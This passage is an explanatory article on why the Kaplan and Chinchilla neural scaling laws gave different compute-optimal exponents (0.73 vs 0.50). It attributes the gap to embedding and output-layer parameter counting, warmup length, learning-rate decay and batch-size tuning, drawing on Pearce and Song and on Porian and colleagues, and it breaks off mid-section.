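# Why the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws disagreed, and what the disagreement means for AI forecasts

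## What did the two studies find, and how far apart were they?

Neural scaling laws are formulas that relate an AI model's performance to its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. Researchers find them by training many models, mostly small ones, and fitting curves to the results. Developers extend the curves to plan large training runs, which cost too much to repeat. Forecasters extend them further to estimate how much data and computing power future systems will need.

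Two influential studies of language models disagree about how to split a training budget between model size and data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) concluded that a developer with more computing power should put most of it into a bigger model. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) concluded that the model and its training data should grow in equal proportion. Researchers usually call the DeepMind paper the Chinchilla study, after a model that DeepMind trained to test its conclusion. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) later traced much of the gap to how the Kaplan study counted parameters, and *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) traced more of it to training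 settings.

### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. N stands for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens the model trains on.

Loss measures how bad a model's predictions are. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text and measured in nats. A loss of 3 nats per token corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2 to about 14%. Loss cannot reach zero because text is not perfectly predictable.

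Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that go into training. A rule of thumb ties it to the other two quantities:

C ≈ 6ND

The 6 in 6ND is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds 4. The rule leaves out a small part of the work. Hoffmann and colleagues made a fuller count for six model sizes, and their totals ranged from 1% below 6ND to 10% above it.

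With C fixed, doubling the model size N means halving the number of training tokens D. A very large model is then trained on too little text to learn much, while a very small one has plenty of text but lacks the capacity to use it. The lowest loss comes from a size in between, and a model of that size, trained on the matching number of tokens, is compute-optimal. Both studies estimated how this best size changes as C grows.

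Both studies found that the best model size N grows with compute C as a power law, N ∝ C^a. On a plot where both axes are logarithmic, a power law is a straight line with slope a. Ten times the compute multiplies the best model size by 10^a. Since the number of training tokens is D = C/6N, the best D grows as C^(1−a), so the data exponent doesn't need to be measured separately. When a is 0.50, model size and data grow at the same rate and the number of tokens per parameter stays constant, but with any higher exponent it falls as compute increases.

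### How the Kaplan study reached 0.73

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most large language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. Their dataset, WebText2, held about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. In most runs, the model updated its parameters 250,000 times, each time after processing a batch of 2^19 tokens (about half a million), for about 131 billion tokens in all. The learning rate, which sets how large each update is, rose to its full value over the first 3,000 of these updates (the warmup) and then fell along a cosine curve, reaching zero at the end of the run.

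The team reused the same training runs for every compute budget. To find the best model size for a budget of C operations, they compared each model's loss when it had used C operations and picked the model with the lowest. For small budgets, that point came very early in a schedule built for a much longer run.

A language model begins with an embedding, a table that turns each token in its vocabulary into a vector, and the models in this study had a second table for the position of each token. Kaplan and colleagues excluded both tables from N and C because, with embeddings counted, loss seemed to depend on a model's number of layers as well as its size. Excluding them put models of different depths on one line, apart from those with fewer than two layers or extreme proportions. The comparison used models trained nearly to convergence, so it is a decent argument for excluding embeddings when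 predicting loss from size, but it does not address how to split a limited compute budget.

The study produced two exponents, and people who compare it with later work sometimes mix them up. The raw one is 0.88. Porian and colleagues give the fitted law as

N = 1.6 × 10⁹ × (C / 8.64 × 10¹⁹)^0.88

where 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs is one petaflop/s-day, the output of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day.

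Kaplan and colleagues did not trust this version, because of the fixed batch. Earlier research had suggested that training has a critical batch size. Below it, larger batches waste little compute; above it, they waste more and more. The critical size grows as the loss falls, and their fit puts it at roughly 90,000 tokens when the loss is 5 nats and about a million when the loss is 3. So a batch of half a million tokens was far too big for weak models and about right for the better ones. To correct for this, they estimated the compute each result would have needed with a very small batch:

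C_min = C / (1 + B/B_crit)

Here B is the actual batch size and B_crit the critical one. At a loss of 5 the formula divides the compute by between 6 and 7, and at a loss of 3 by only about 1.5. On the log-log plot, the cheap runs slide a long way to the left and the expensive ones barely move. The line gets longer and flatter, and its slope drops from 0.88 to 0.73:

N = 1.3 × 10⁹ × (C_min / 8.64 × 10¹⁹)^0.73

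Kaplan and colleagues recommended this adjusted law for predictions, and Hoffmann and colleagues later argued against it. It leaves an exponent of only 0.27 for data, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data."

### How the Chinchilla study reached 0.50

Hoffmann and colleagues worked at a larger scale, training over 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They counted all parameters, including embeddings. They also matched the cosine learning-rate schedule to the length of each run, so short runs finished with a low learning rate, as long runs did.

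They then estimated the exponent in three ways:

- **Lowest point on the training curves.** They trained each model size with four schedule lengths, found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute, and fitted a line through the winners. This gave 0.50.
- **IsoFLOP profiles.** They fixed nine compute budgets, trained a range of model sizes at each, and used a parabola to locate the size with the lowest loss. A line through the nine sizes had a slope of 0.49.
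- **A formula for the loss.** They fitted L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to the final losses of all these runs and solved for the best N at each C, which gives an exponent of β/(α+β), or 0.46. As Pearce and Song note, a later re-analysis reported errors in this fit.

In the formula, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The A term is the penalty for a finite model, and the B term is the penalty for finite data.

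The three methods share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate experiments would be. Still, none of their exponents is close to 0.73. When Hoffmann and colleagues resampled their data, the IsoFLOP exponent mostly stayed between 0.46 and 0.53. They also repeated the IsoFLOP analysis on two other datasets and got 0.50 for C4, a collection of web text, and 0.53 for computer code from GitHub. An unusual choice of text at DeepMind therefore seems unlikely to have caused the disagreement.

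### The gap in numbers

Suppose a developer gets ten times more compute. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.73, the best model becomes about 5.4 times larger and trains on 1.9 times as much data. With Chinchilla's 0.50, model size and data both grow by a factor of 3.2. The two laws nearly agree for small models. At 1.92 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the first Chinchilla method gives a best size of 400 million parameters, and the adjusted Kaplan law gives about 430 million.

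The trouble comes from extrapolation, since the gap widens by a factor of about 1.7 with every tenfold increase in compute. At 1.23 × 10²² FLOPs the two figures are 10 billion and 49 billion. At the budget DeepMind spent on Chinchilla, 5.88 × 10²³ FLOPs, the adjusted Kaplan law gives

1.3 × 10⁹ × (5.88 × 10²³ / 8.64 × 10¹⁹)^0.73 ≈ 800 billion parameters

and dividing C by 6N leaves about 120 billion tokens. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The two recipes cost the same and differ by a factor of nearly 12 in both quantities. (The raw law, with its 0.88, would give 3.8 trillion parameters and 26 billion tokens.)

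This calculation is a little unfair to the Kaplan study, because it ignores the batch-size adjustment and uses the full C instead of C_min. For a run at the critical batch size, C_min is half of C, and the law gives about 490 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. That is still seven times Chinchilla's size. Hoffmann and colleagues seem to have made the same adjustment in a small test. They put the Kaplan recommendation for 10²¹ FLOPs at 4.68 billion parameters, exactly what the formula gives with C halved. They then trained two models with the same 10²¹ FLOPs each, one of about that size and one of 2.80 billion parameters, close to their own recommendation. The smaller model ended with the lower loss.

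Kaplan and colleagues had warned that their laws could not hold forever. Their recipe increased data so slowly that the loss they predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss achievable with that much data. They put that point at around 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10²³ FLOPs, give or take a factor of ten. Chinchilla's budget is just below it, so the starkest version of the disagreement comes from extrapolating the Kaplan law almost to where Kaplan and colleagues expected it to fail.

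### The models built in between, and the Chinchilla test

Developers trained large models before the question was settled. OpenAI trained GPT-3 and all the smaller models in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) on 300 billion tokens each. Others trained bigger models on roughly the same amount of data. DeepMind's Gopher, the largest model in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), had 280 billion parameters, and Megatron-Turing NLG (MT-NLG), from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion.

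| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

These developers followed the general direction of the Kaplan law, using more parameters and hardly any more data, but none followed it exactly. GPT-3 used about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs by the 6ND rule. For that much compute, the adjusted law gives about 520 billion parameters, or 310 billion with C halved.

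Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate the best model size for Gopher's compute budget, and got 40 to 70 billion parameters. To test this, they used the same budget to train Chinchilla, a model at the top of that range. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times the data.

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on almost every test. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it averaged 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% and did worse in only four subjects. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a broad collection of language tests, it averaged 65.1% against 54.4% and did worse on four. It also predicted text better on every part of the Pile, a large collection of English text and code, although Hoffmann and colleagues caution that a model trained on so much more data is more likely to have seen some of the test passages. Chinchilla also needed much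 less compute to run because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

Besides training on more data than Gopher, Chinchilla used a different optimizer (the algorithm that updates the parameters), a higher-precision copy of its weights during training and a slightly modified tokenizer. In a side experiment with a 680-million-parameter model, the optimizer and precision changes alone gave a clear improvement, so they probably account for some of Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher. The comparison also involves only two large models. It is good evidence that 280 billion parameters was too many for that budget, but it can't distinguish an exponent of 0.50 from one of, say, 0.55. The evidence for the exponent comes from the 400 smaller runs.

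### Hoffmann and colleagues' own explanation

Hoffmann and colleagues offered two reasons why the Kaplan study had come out so differently.

One difference between the studies was the learning-rate schedule. A model stopped partway through a long cosine curve still has a high learning rate, so its loss is higher than it would have been on a schedule of the right length. The Kaplan study used losses from partway through long runs to estimate how well shorter runs would do. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this made training on little data look less effective than it is, and contributed to the conclusion that models should grow faster than data. As evidence, they showed that performance drops noticeably when the cosine curve extends more than 25% beyond the end of training. A schedule includes both warmup and decay, and their wording doesn't make clear which they meant. Porian and colleagues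 take them to mean the decay, since that is the only part Hoffmann and colleagues varied in this experiment.

The other reason was that the relationship between compute and the best model size may curve on a log-log plot. If it does, a straight line fitted to small models will have a different slope from one fitted to large models. Most of the models in the Hoffmann study had more than 500 million parameters, while many in the Kaplan study had fewer than 100 million. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in their own results, where lines fitted to the first, middle and last thirds of their lowest-loss points led to different predictions. They left the bend out of their power laws, but noted that it might make the best models at very large compute budgets even smaller than those laws predicted.

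## How can leaving out embedding parameters change the exponent?

Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in their results. Pearce and Song calculated that a much stronger bend should appear among smaller models if the parameter count excludes embeddings, as it did in the Kaplan study. A straight line fitted to the bent part is too steep. For their main argument, Pearce and Song trained no new models. They rewrote the Chinchilla study's loss formula in Kaplan's units and calculated the exponent that someone would have measured with models of Kaplan's sizes. They got 0.74 to 0.78, depending on the constants they used.

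### How embeddings shrink as a share of the model

The number of parameters in an embedding table is the number of tokens in the vocabulary times the model's width, d, which is the length of each vector. The rest of a transformer has about 12 × (number of layers) × d² parameters. Developers usually add layers as they widen a model, and if the ratio of width to layers stays fixed, the rest of the model grows as d³. Doubling the width then doubles the embedding parameters and multiplies the other parameters by eight.

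Write N for the parameters outside the embedding. Since N grows as d³, the width grows as the cube root of N, and the embedding grows with it:

Total parameters = N + ωN^(1/3)

The constant ω depends on the vocabulary and on the ratio of width to layers. Kaplan and colleagues did not list the shapes of their models, so the fixed ratio is an assumption, though it seems a reasonable one. They found that models of very different shapes do about equally well at a given N. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Pearce and Song judged from the Kaplan study's plots that a ratio of about 40 was sensible at every scale.

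To estimate ω, they used the 50 models listed in the Chinchilla study's appendix, which range from 44 million to 16 billion parameters, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They let the power vary instead of fixing it at one third. The fit gave a power of 0.34 and ω = 47,491, which implies a width-to-layers ratio of 39. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the listed parameter counts differ by up to 15.2% from those given by a standard formula for the same architectures. This hardly matters here, because taking the cube root reduces a 15% error to about 5%.

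### Why the result is no longer a power law

The Chinchilla formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, uses total parameters. Replacing its N with the expression above gives

L = E + A/(N + ωN^(1/3))^α + B/(C/6N)^β

Here C is non-embedding compute, 6ND, so the number of tokens D is C/6N. To find the best N for a given C, Pearce and Song differentiated the loss with respect to N and set the result to zero. With total parameters and total compute, this step gives a clean power law with an exponent of β/(α+β). In Kaplan's units it gives

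C = 6N × (βB/αA)^(1/β) × (N + ωN^(1/3))^((1+α)/β) × (N + (ω/3)N^(1/3))^(−1/β)

The last two brackets each add a term in N^(1/3) to a term in N. The N^(1/3) term dominates in tiny models and the N term in large ones, so on log-log axes the relationship is a curve that straightens out at both ends. The slope at any point is the local exponent, which is roughly the exponent a researcher would get by fitting a power law over a short range around that point.

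The table below applies these equations to four model sizes. It uses the constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), in which the research group Epoch AI refitted the formula to the Chinchilla data. The last two columns give the number of training tokens at which each model size is the best choice, first for a fixed budget of non-embedding compute and then for a fixed budget of total compute.

| Non-embedding parameters | Total parameters | Embedding share | Local exponent | Best tokens, non-embedding budget | Best tokens, total budget |
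|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.7 million | 83% | 0.96 | 1.5 billion | 0.17 billion |
| 10 million | 20 million | 51% | 0.85 | 1.7 billion | 0.56 billion |
| 100 million | 122 million | 18% | 0.61 | 4.4 billion | 3.1 billion |
| 1.58 billion | 1.64 billion | 3.4% | 0.53 | 39 billion | 36 billion |

If a developer with a fixed non-embedding compute budget makes N 1% bigger, they must train on 1% fewer tokens, whatever the scale. At 100 million parameters, the whole model grows by 0.88%, nearly as much as the data shrinks. At 1 million, it grows by only 0.45%, because most of the model is embedding and the embedding grows slowly. So for tiny models, increasing N looks like a poor use of compute, and the best choice under this way of counting is a smaller model trained on about nine times as much data as it would otherwise get.

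The exchange improves as models grow, and the best N catches up. Until it does, almost all the extra compute goes into making the model larger. Between the first two rows, N rises tenfold while the number of tokens rises by just 14%. Anyone who studied only that range would conclude that data hardly matters.

The local exponent is about 0.76 for models with a thousand parameters, peaks at 0.98 near 2 million, and then falls towards 0.51, the value these constants give for total parameters. It starts near 0.76 because the embedding is nearly the whole model at that size, so the total parameter count grows as N^(1/3), where N is the number of non-embedding parameters. The part of the loss due to finite model size then shrinks as N^(−α/3), and the exponent becomes β/(α/3+β).

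### What a straight line through the curve would show

No single point on this curve can represent all the models in the Kaplan study, so Pearce and Song simulated the whole study. They took 20 model sizes, evenly spaced on a log scale from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, excluding embeddings, and used the formula to generate a training curve for each. Then they fitted a power law through the lowest points on these curves, as in the first Chinchilla method. The exponent was 0.78 with Epoch AI's constants and 0.74 with Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants, compared with Kaplan's adjusted figure of 0.73.

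The closer match comes from the original constants, which are less trustworthy because that fit had errors. But the shift is almost the same size with either set of constants. With total parameters, the two sets give exponents of 0.51 and 0.46, and the change of units and scale adds 0.27 or 0.28.

Leaving out embedding parameters raises the exponent substantially only when the study includes small models. Above a billion parameters, the embedding is a few per cent of the model, and the local exponent is no higher than about 0.54 whichever parameters a researcher counts. Using small models would not raise the exponent if the researcher counted total parameters, because the formula gives the same exponent for total parameters at every model size. Hoffmann and colleagues could therefore have pointed to the small models in the Kaplan study and still missed most of the explanation.

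### The same runs with two exponents

Pearce and Song checked their calculation by training five models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters, on 262 to 524 million tokens of BookCorpus, a dataset of books. The context length, or how much text a model can look at when it makes a prediction, was only 16 tokens. They tried four learning rates for each model size and kept the best. From the same five runs, they got an exponent of 0.49 using total parameters and total compute, and 0.74 using non-embedding parameters and non-embedding compute. Changing the learning-rate schedule made much less difference.

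These are very odd language models. The smallest is almost entirely an embedding table, because with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of only 16 numbers each already take up 0.8 million parameters. Still, the models provide a test of the theory, and the result roughly agrees with its prediction. For models of this size with Chinchilla's proportions and the larger vocabulary, the equation gives local exponents between about 0.76 and 0.83, not far from the measured 0.74.

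Two later experiments reproduced the effect with bigger models. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) trained two-layer transformers with widths from 64 to 2,048. With embeddings counted, model size and data grew at nearly the same rate. Without them, the size exponent was 0.742. The data exponent was 0.386, and the two should add up to 1, so these fits are a bit loose. Because all the models had the same depth, the embedding parameters grew as the square root of the other parameters, not as the cube root as in Pearce and Song's formula. The effect evidently doesn't depend on the exact power.

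In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, Saunders, Ren and He (2026) studied networks whose units pass on binary spikes instead of continuous values. Their models had 58 million to 1 billion total parameters, and they looked for the best size at each of four compute budgets. They got an exponent of 0.75 when they left out the embedding and output layers, 0.62 when they included the output layer, and 0.56 when they counted all parameters. A straight line fitted the points about equally well each time, with an R² of about 0.996, so a researcher can't tell from the quality of the fit that leaving out parameters has inflated the exponent. Four budgets is very few, though, and when Saunders and colleagues dropped one at a time, the exponent for all parameters varied between 0.53 and 0.62.

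Pearce and Song's formula counts the token embedding and the output layer as one table and includes compute for it. This is right if the two layers share their weights, as they probably did in the Kaplan study. The layers are the same size, but looking up a token's vector in the embedding takes almost no computation, while the output layer has to do a full multiplication for every token. So in models where the layers have separate weights, most of the distortion in the compute budget should come from leaving out the output layer. When Porian and colleagues added only that layer to the compute count in a replication of the Kaplan study, the exponent fell from 0.835 to 0.706.

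### Loss against compute

The two studies also disagreed about how fast loss falls as compute grows, when model size is always optimal for the compute available. Kaplan and colleagues fitted L ∝ C^(−0.057). The Chinchilla formula implies L − E ∝ C^(−0.155) with the original constants and C^(−0.178) with Epoch AI's. The Chinchilla exponents are about three times as large, but they apply only to the part of the loss above the constant E, while Kaplan's law has no such constant and describes the whole loss.

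Much of the gap between the exponents closes when both laws describe the same quantity. If a model has a loss of 3 nats and the irreducible loss E is about 1.82, as Epoch AI estimates, only 1.18 nats, or 39% of the loss, can shrink. An exponent of 0.178 for that part corresponds to an exponent of 0.178 × 0.39, or about 0.07, for the total loss.

Pearce and Song reran their simulation for loss, using non-embedding compute, Kaplan's model sizes and no constant in the fitted law. They got an exponent of 0.069 with Epoch AI's constants and 0.066 with the original ones. A law without a constant fits the simulated points well in these units and over this range, and Pearce and Song speculate that this is why Kaplan and colleagues chose one. Leaving out the constant affects other scaling laws too. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports that, for six language models from the Pythia family,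 the exponent for loss against model size differs nearly twofold depending on whether the fit includes a constant. The way researchers count compute also has an effect. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares three formulas for compute, and the one that includes embeddings gives the steepest law.

The match is slightly weaker than it looks, because Pearce and Song compare their results with two different versions of Kaplan's. They use the exponent corrected for batch size for model size (0.73), but the uncorrected one for loss (0.057). The corrected exponent for loss is 0.050, which Kaplan and colleagues recommended for predictions.

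### Weak points

The simulation relies on the Chinchilla formula far below the sizes it came from. By Pearce and Song's own conversion, 14 of their 20 simulated models are smaller than the smallest one in the Chinchilla study. Nothing guarantees that the same α and β hold for a model with 440,000 parameters, nearly all of them embeddings. The best evidence that the formula stretches that far is the exponent of 0.49 in their own experiment, and that rests on five models with a 16-token context. (Pearce and Song report that context length did not seem to affect the exponent.)

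Pearce and Song also used the wrong value of ω for Kaplan's study. Kaplan's models had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a second embedding table for 1,024 positions. Putting those numbers into Pearce and Song's formula gives an ω of about 76,000. The curve keeps its shape but shifts to models about twice as large, so the peak moves from 2 million parameters to 4 million. A straight line over Kaplan's range then becomes slightly steeper, which takes the result a little further from 0.73. The error is small and doesn't threaten the argument, but it means the second decimal place deserves little weight.

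The simulation has no batch size in it, so it makes sense to compare it with Kaplan's batch-adjusted exponent of 0.73. It doesn't explain why the raw exponent was 0.88. Its result is close enough to 0.73 that parameter counting and scale could account for the whole gap between the studies. If they do, every other difference must have had little effect, or the effects must have cancelled out. Pearce and Song list several of these differences, including the datasets, tokenizers, position embeddings and warmup schedules, and suggest that all of them were minor. A calculation that starts from the Chinchilla formula can't check this, because the formula contains none of them.

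### Which parameters should a study count?

Pearce and Song advise researchers to report total parameters and total compute, and to include a constant in any law that relates loss to compute. They argue that embeddings should count toward a model's size because they contribute to what the model can do. As evidence, they point out that embeddings capture relationships between words, and that language models learn representations of space and time that researchers can read out.

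Kaplan and colleagues left out embedding parameters so that models of different depths would fall on a single line. Later work gives this choice some support. *Predictable Scale* (2025) fitted loss formulas with and without embeddings to models with 0.2 to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters, then used them to predict the loss of a model with 25.1 billion. Both formulas worked well within the fitted range. At 25.1 billion, the formula with embeddings was off by 0.029, and the one without them was off by less than a quarter of that. This is only one test point, but it goes against Pearce and Song's advice to count embeddings.

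Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the method of counting parameters hardly mattered. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, the range where the curve from Pearce and Song's equation bends most, and tried six ways of counting. Each gave a reasonable law, and careful tuning of the training settings made far more difference.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Lourie and colleagues and *Predictable Scale* both examined how well a formula predicts loss from model size and data. Several ways of counting parameters can work for this, because a flexible formula can compensate for a different count by changing its constants. But when researchers divide a compute budget between model size and data, the count also determines the estimated training compute, and leaving out the output layer makes that estimate too low for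 small models. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey that refitted Porian and colleagues' models, found that leaving embeddings out of N gave substantially different laws, which diverged further at larger scales.

A researcher can use one parameter count to measure model size and another to estimate compute. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) measures size in non-embedding parameters, because they give a tighter fit, but estimates total compute. This removes the bias from the compute budget and keeps the single trend that Kaplan and colleagues wanted, as long as the models share a fixed ratio of width to depth. Pearce and Song's conversion can partly repair laws already published in non-embedding terms. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses it to restate older laws in total parameters before using them alongside Chinchilla's.

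## What did retraining the models reveal about the other causes?

Pearce and Song's calculation couldn't test whether training settings mattered. That required retraining the models, which Porian and colleagues did in over 900 runs. They began with a setup close to Kaplan's and got an exponent close to Kaplan's raw 0.88. They then corrected one suspected fault at a time until the exponent reached about 0.50.

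### The experiment

Porian and colleagues trained models in 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, counting the output layer but not the embedding. They used two datasets. OpenWebText2 has about 30 billion tokens of Reddit-linked text and resembles the data in the Kaplan study. RefinedWeb has about 600 billion tokens of general web text and resembles roughly half of the Chinchilla data. They set 12 compute budgets, each double the one before, from 1.25 × 10¹⁶ to 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. At each budget they compared models of different sizes and interpolated to find the size with the lowest loss, much as in Chinchilla's IsoFLOP method. The whole project used about 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or half a per cent of what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

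The starting point used the same batch size, warmup and decay as the Kaplan study, and a vocabulary of almost the same size. But its architecture was newer, based on Meta's Llama models, and the models processed longer stretches of text. Outsiders can't do an exact check because Kaplan's raw data is not public, so *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses Porian and colleagues' Kaplan-style runs as a stand-in.

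| Setup | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Tokens per parameter at the best size (RefinedWeb) | Best size at Chinchilla's compute (RefinedWeb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 | 3 trillion |
| Output-layer compute counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 | 787 billion |
| Warmup also shortened | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 | 292 billion |
| Cosine decay also matched to run length | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 | 183 billion |
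| Batch size, learning rate and β2 tuned, with no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 | 77 billion |

The tuned runs keep the corrected count and the short warmup but drop the matched decay. Their prediction for Chinchilla's compute budget is 77 billion parameters, close to Chinchilla's actual 70 billion.

A straight line fits the points well in every row. On RefinedWeb, R² is 0.999 for Kaplan's setup and 0.997 for the tuned one, so no one could have told from the first plot that it was wrong.

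### The output layer

The Kaplan study left both the embedding and output layers out of its compute count, although only the embedding layer uses almost no compute. Porian and colleagues suggest this may be because Kaplan's models used the same weights for both layers.

In the smallest of the 16 models, the output layer has 4.8 million parameters and the other layers that do multiplications have 0.33 million. Kaplan's count excludes the output layer, so it leaves out 94% of the compute in that model and 8% in the largest.

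Leaving out the output layer understates the compute that small models use. From the second-smallest model to the smallest, the parameter count without that layer falls by more than two thirds, so the smallest model can train on 3.2 times as many tokens for the same counted compute. Its actual compute per token is only 31% lower. At low compute, the smallest models therefore appear to be the best size when larger ones are better, which lowers the bottom end of the line and makes it steeper.

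### The warmup

Kaplan's warmup of 3,000 updates came to 1.57 billion tokens. That is a small part of a full-length run but far too long for a small model on a small compute budget. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, a 5-million-parameter model would train on about 100 million tokens and finish less than a tenth of the way through the warmup, with its learning rate still very low.

When compute is scarce, the best option is to train an even smaller model on enough tokens to get through most of the warmup. The measured optimum at small budgets therefore has too few parameters and too many tokens. At larger budgets, the warmup is already over, so the best number of tokens grows slowly and most of the extra compute goes into model size. As a result, the best model size rises steeply with compute. Porian and colleagues point out that the problem is visible in one of Kaplan's plots, where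 the best number of updates is below or close to 3,000 for many budgets.

They replaced the fixed warmup with one that lasts as many tokens as the model has parameters, and the exponent fell to 0.602. The exact length doesn't seem to matter much. In a test with a 108-million-parameter model, warmups from a quarter to eight times this length gave losses within 0.02 nats of each other. A warmup sixteen times as long, slightly longer than Kaplan's, raised the loss by 0.05 nats.

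### Was learning-rate decay to blame?

Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the learning-rate schedule. They showed that a decay of the wrong length raises the loss, but not that it changes the best model size. The best size depends on how models compare at the same budget, so if matching the decay to the length of training lowers all their losses by a similar amount, the best size stays the same.

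The learning rate hardly decayed in the Kaplan-style runs. At these budgets the best run was never longer than 10 billion tokens, and by then a cosine curve that lasts 131 billion tokens has fallen by less than 1.5%. To test the explanation, Porian and colleagues trained about seven models from scratch for every budget, each with a cosine curve that ended exactly when the budget ran out. This roughly doubled the compute the experiment needed. The loss fell substantially, and by more at larger budgets, but the exponent moved only from 0.602 to 0.571.

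Over the long extrapolation to Chinchilla's compute budget, a change of 0.03 in the exponent cuts the predicted model size from 292 billion parameters to 183 billion. But the tuned models gave an exponent of 0.497 with a constant learning rate, so matching the learning rate decay to the length of each training run can't be necessary for the Chinchilla result.

Pearce and Song reached the same conclusion with their five tiny models. Counting total parameters throughout, they tried four training schemes:

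| Learning rate | Decay | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 for every model | None | 0.58 |
| Best of four for each model | None | 0.49 |
| Best of four for each model | One cosine run per model size | 0.46 |
| Best of four for each model | Six cosine runs of different lengths per model size | 0.49 |

Pearce and Song describe the single cosine run as Kaplan's approach and the six runs as Chinchilla's. If Hoffmann and colleagues were right, switching from one run to six should have lowered the exponent substantially, but it rose by 0.03. With only five models and no error bars, that rise may well be noise, but there is no sign of a large fall. Choosing a learning rate for each model had a larger effect, lowering the exponent by 0.09.

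Hoffmann and colleagues were partly right if their claim covered warmup as well as decay, because shortening the warmup lowered the exponent by about 0.10. But Porian and colleagues point out that later papers took the claim to be about decay.

Older explanations still circulate. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) attributes the discrepancy to Kaplan's use of losses from early in training instead of from runs trained to convergence, and cites neither of the 2024 papers at that point. Kaplan's use of early losses can't be the main cause, because the Chinchilla runs did not go to convergence either, and Porian and colleagues got 0.497 from losses measured partway through runs. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) still describes the source of the discrepancy as hard to pinpoint. By contrast, *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling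 Language Models with Momentum* gives Porian and colleagues' three causes, and Schaeffer and colleagues mention both 2024 explanations.

### Batch size and the optimizer

The Kaplan study used about half a million tokens per update, whatever the size of the model. A 5-million-parameter model trained on 100 million tokens therefore gets only about 200 updates, which is probably too few. A smaller model with the same compute budget processes more tokens, so it gets more updates. This is another reason why small compute budgets favour models that are too small.

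Kaplan and colleagues had corrected for batch size with a formula. Porian and colleagues searched for better settings directly, in 642 runs on six models with up to 221 million parameters. They varied the batch size, the learning rate and β2, a setting of the AdamW optimizer. AdamW uses gradients, which indicate how to change each parameter, and scales each update using a running average of their recent squares. β2 controls how far back this average reaches, roughly 20 updates at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. Small batches need the longer average because their gradients are noisier. With β2 fixed at 0.95, small batches did badly, and the best batch size for small models did not follow the trend.

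Porian and colleagues used these runs to fit power laws for the best batch size and learning rate at each model size. The best batch size grows from about 41,000 tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest, while the best learning rate falls from 0.013 to 0.0024. Because the laws were fitted to models with at most 108 million parameters, they tested the predictions on the 901-million-parameter model. They trained it on 14 billion tokens with the predicted settings and with 12 other combinations, and the predicted settings gave the lowest loss.

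Tuning brought the exponent down to 0.497 on RefinedWeb. On OpenWebText2, where they reused the settings without searching again, it was 0.518.

Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at small budgets, but by very little at large ones. The curve of loss against compute from the original Kaplan-style analysis almost coincides with the one from the tuned runs, because two errors nearly cancel. Poor training made the losses of small models too high, and leaving out the output layer made their compute look too low. A study with Kaplan's faults can therefore get the loss at a given budget about right and still be badly wrong about the best model size.

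### Could the tuning have favoured Chinchilla's answer?

Porian and colleagues tuned every model at 20 tokens per parameter, which is Chinchilla's ratio. If the tuned settings work better near that ratio than at others, they will favour models trained near it and bias the exponent towards 0.50.

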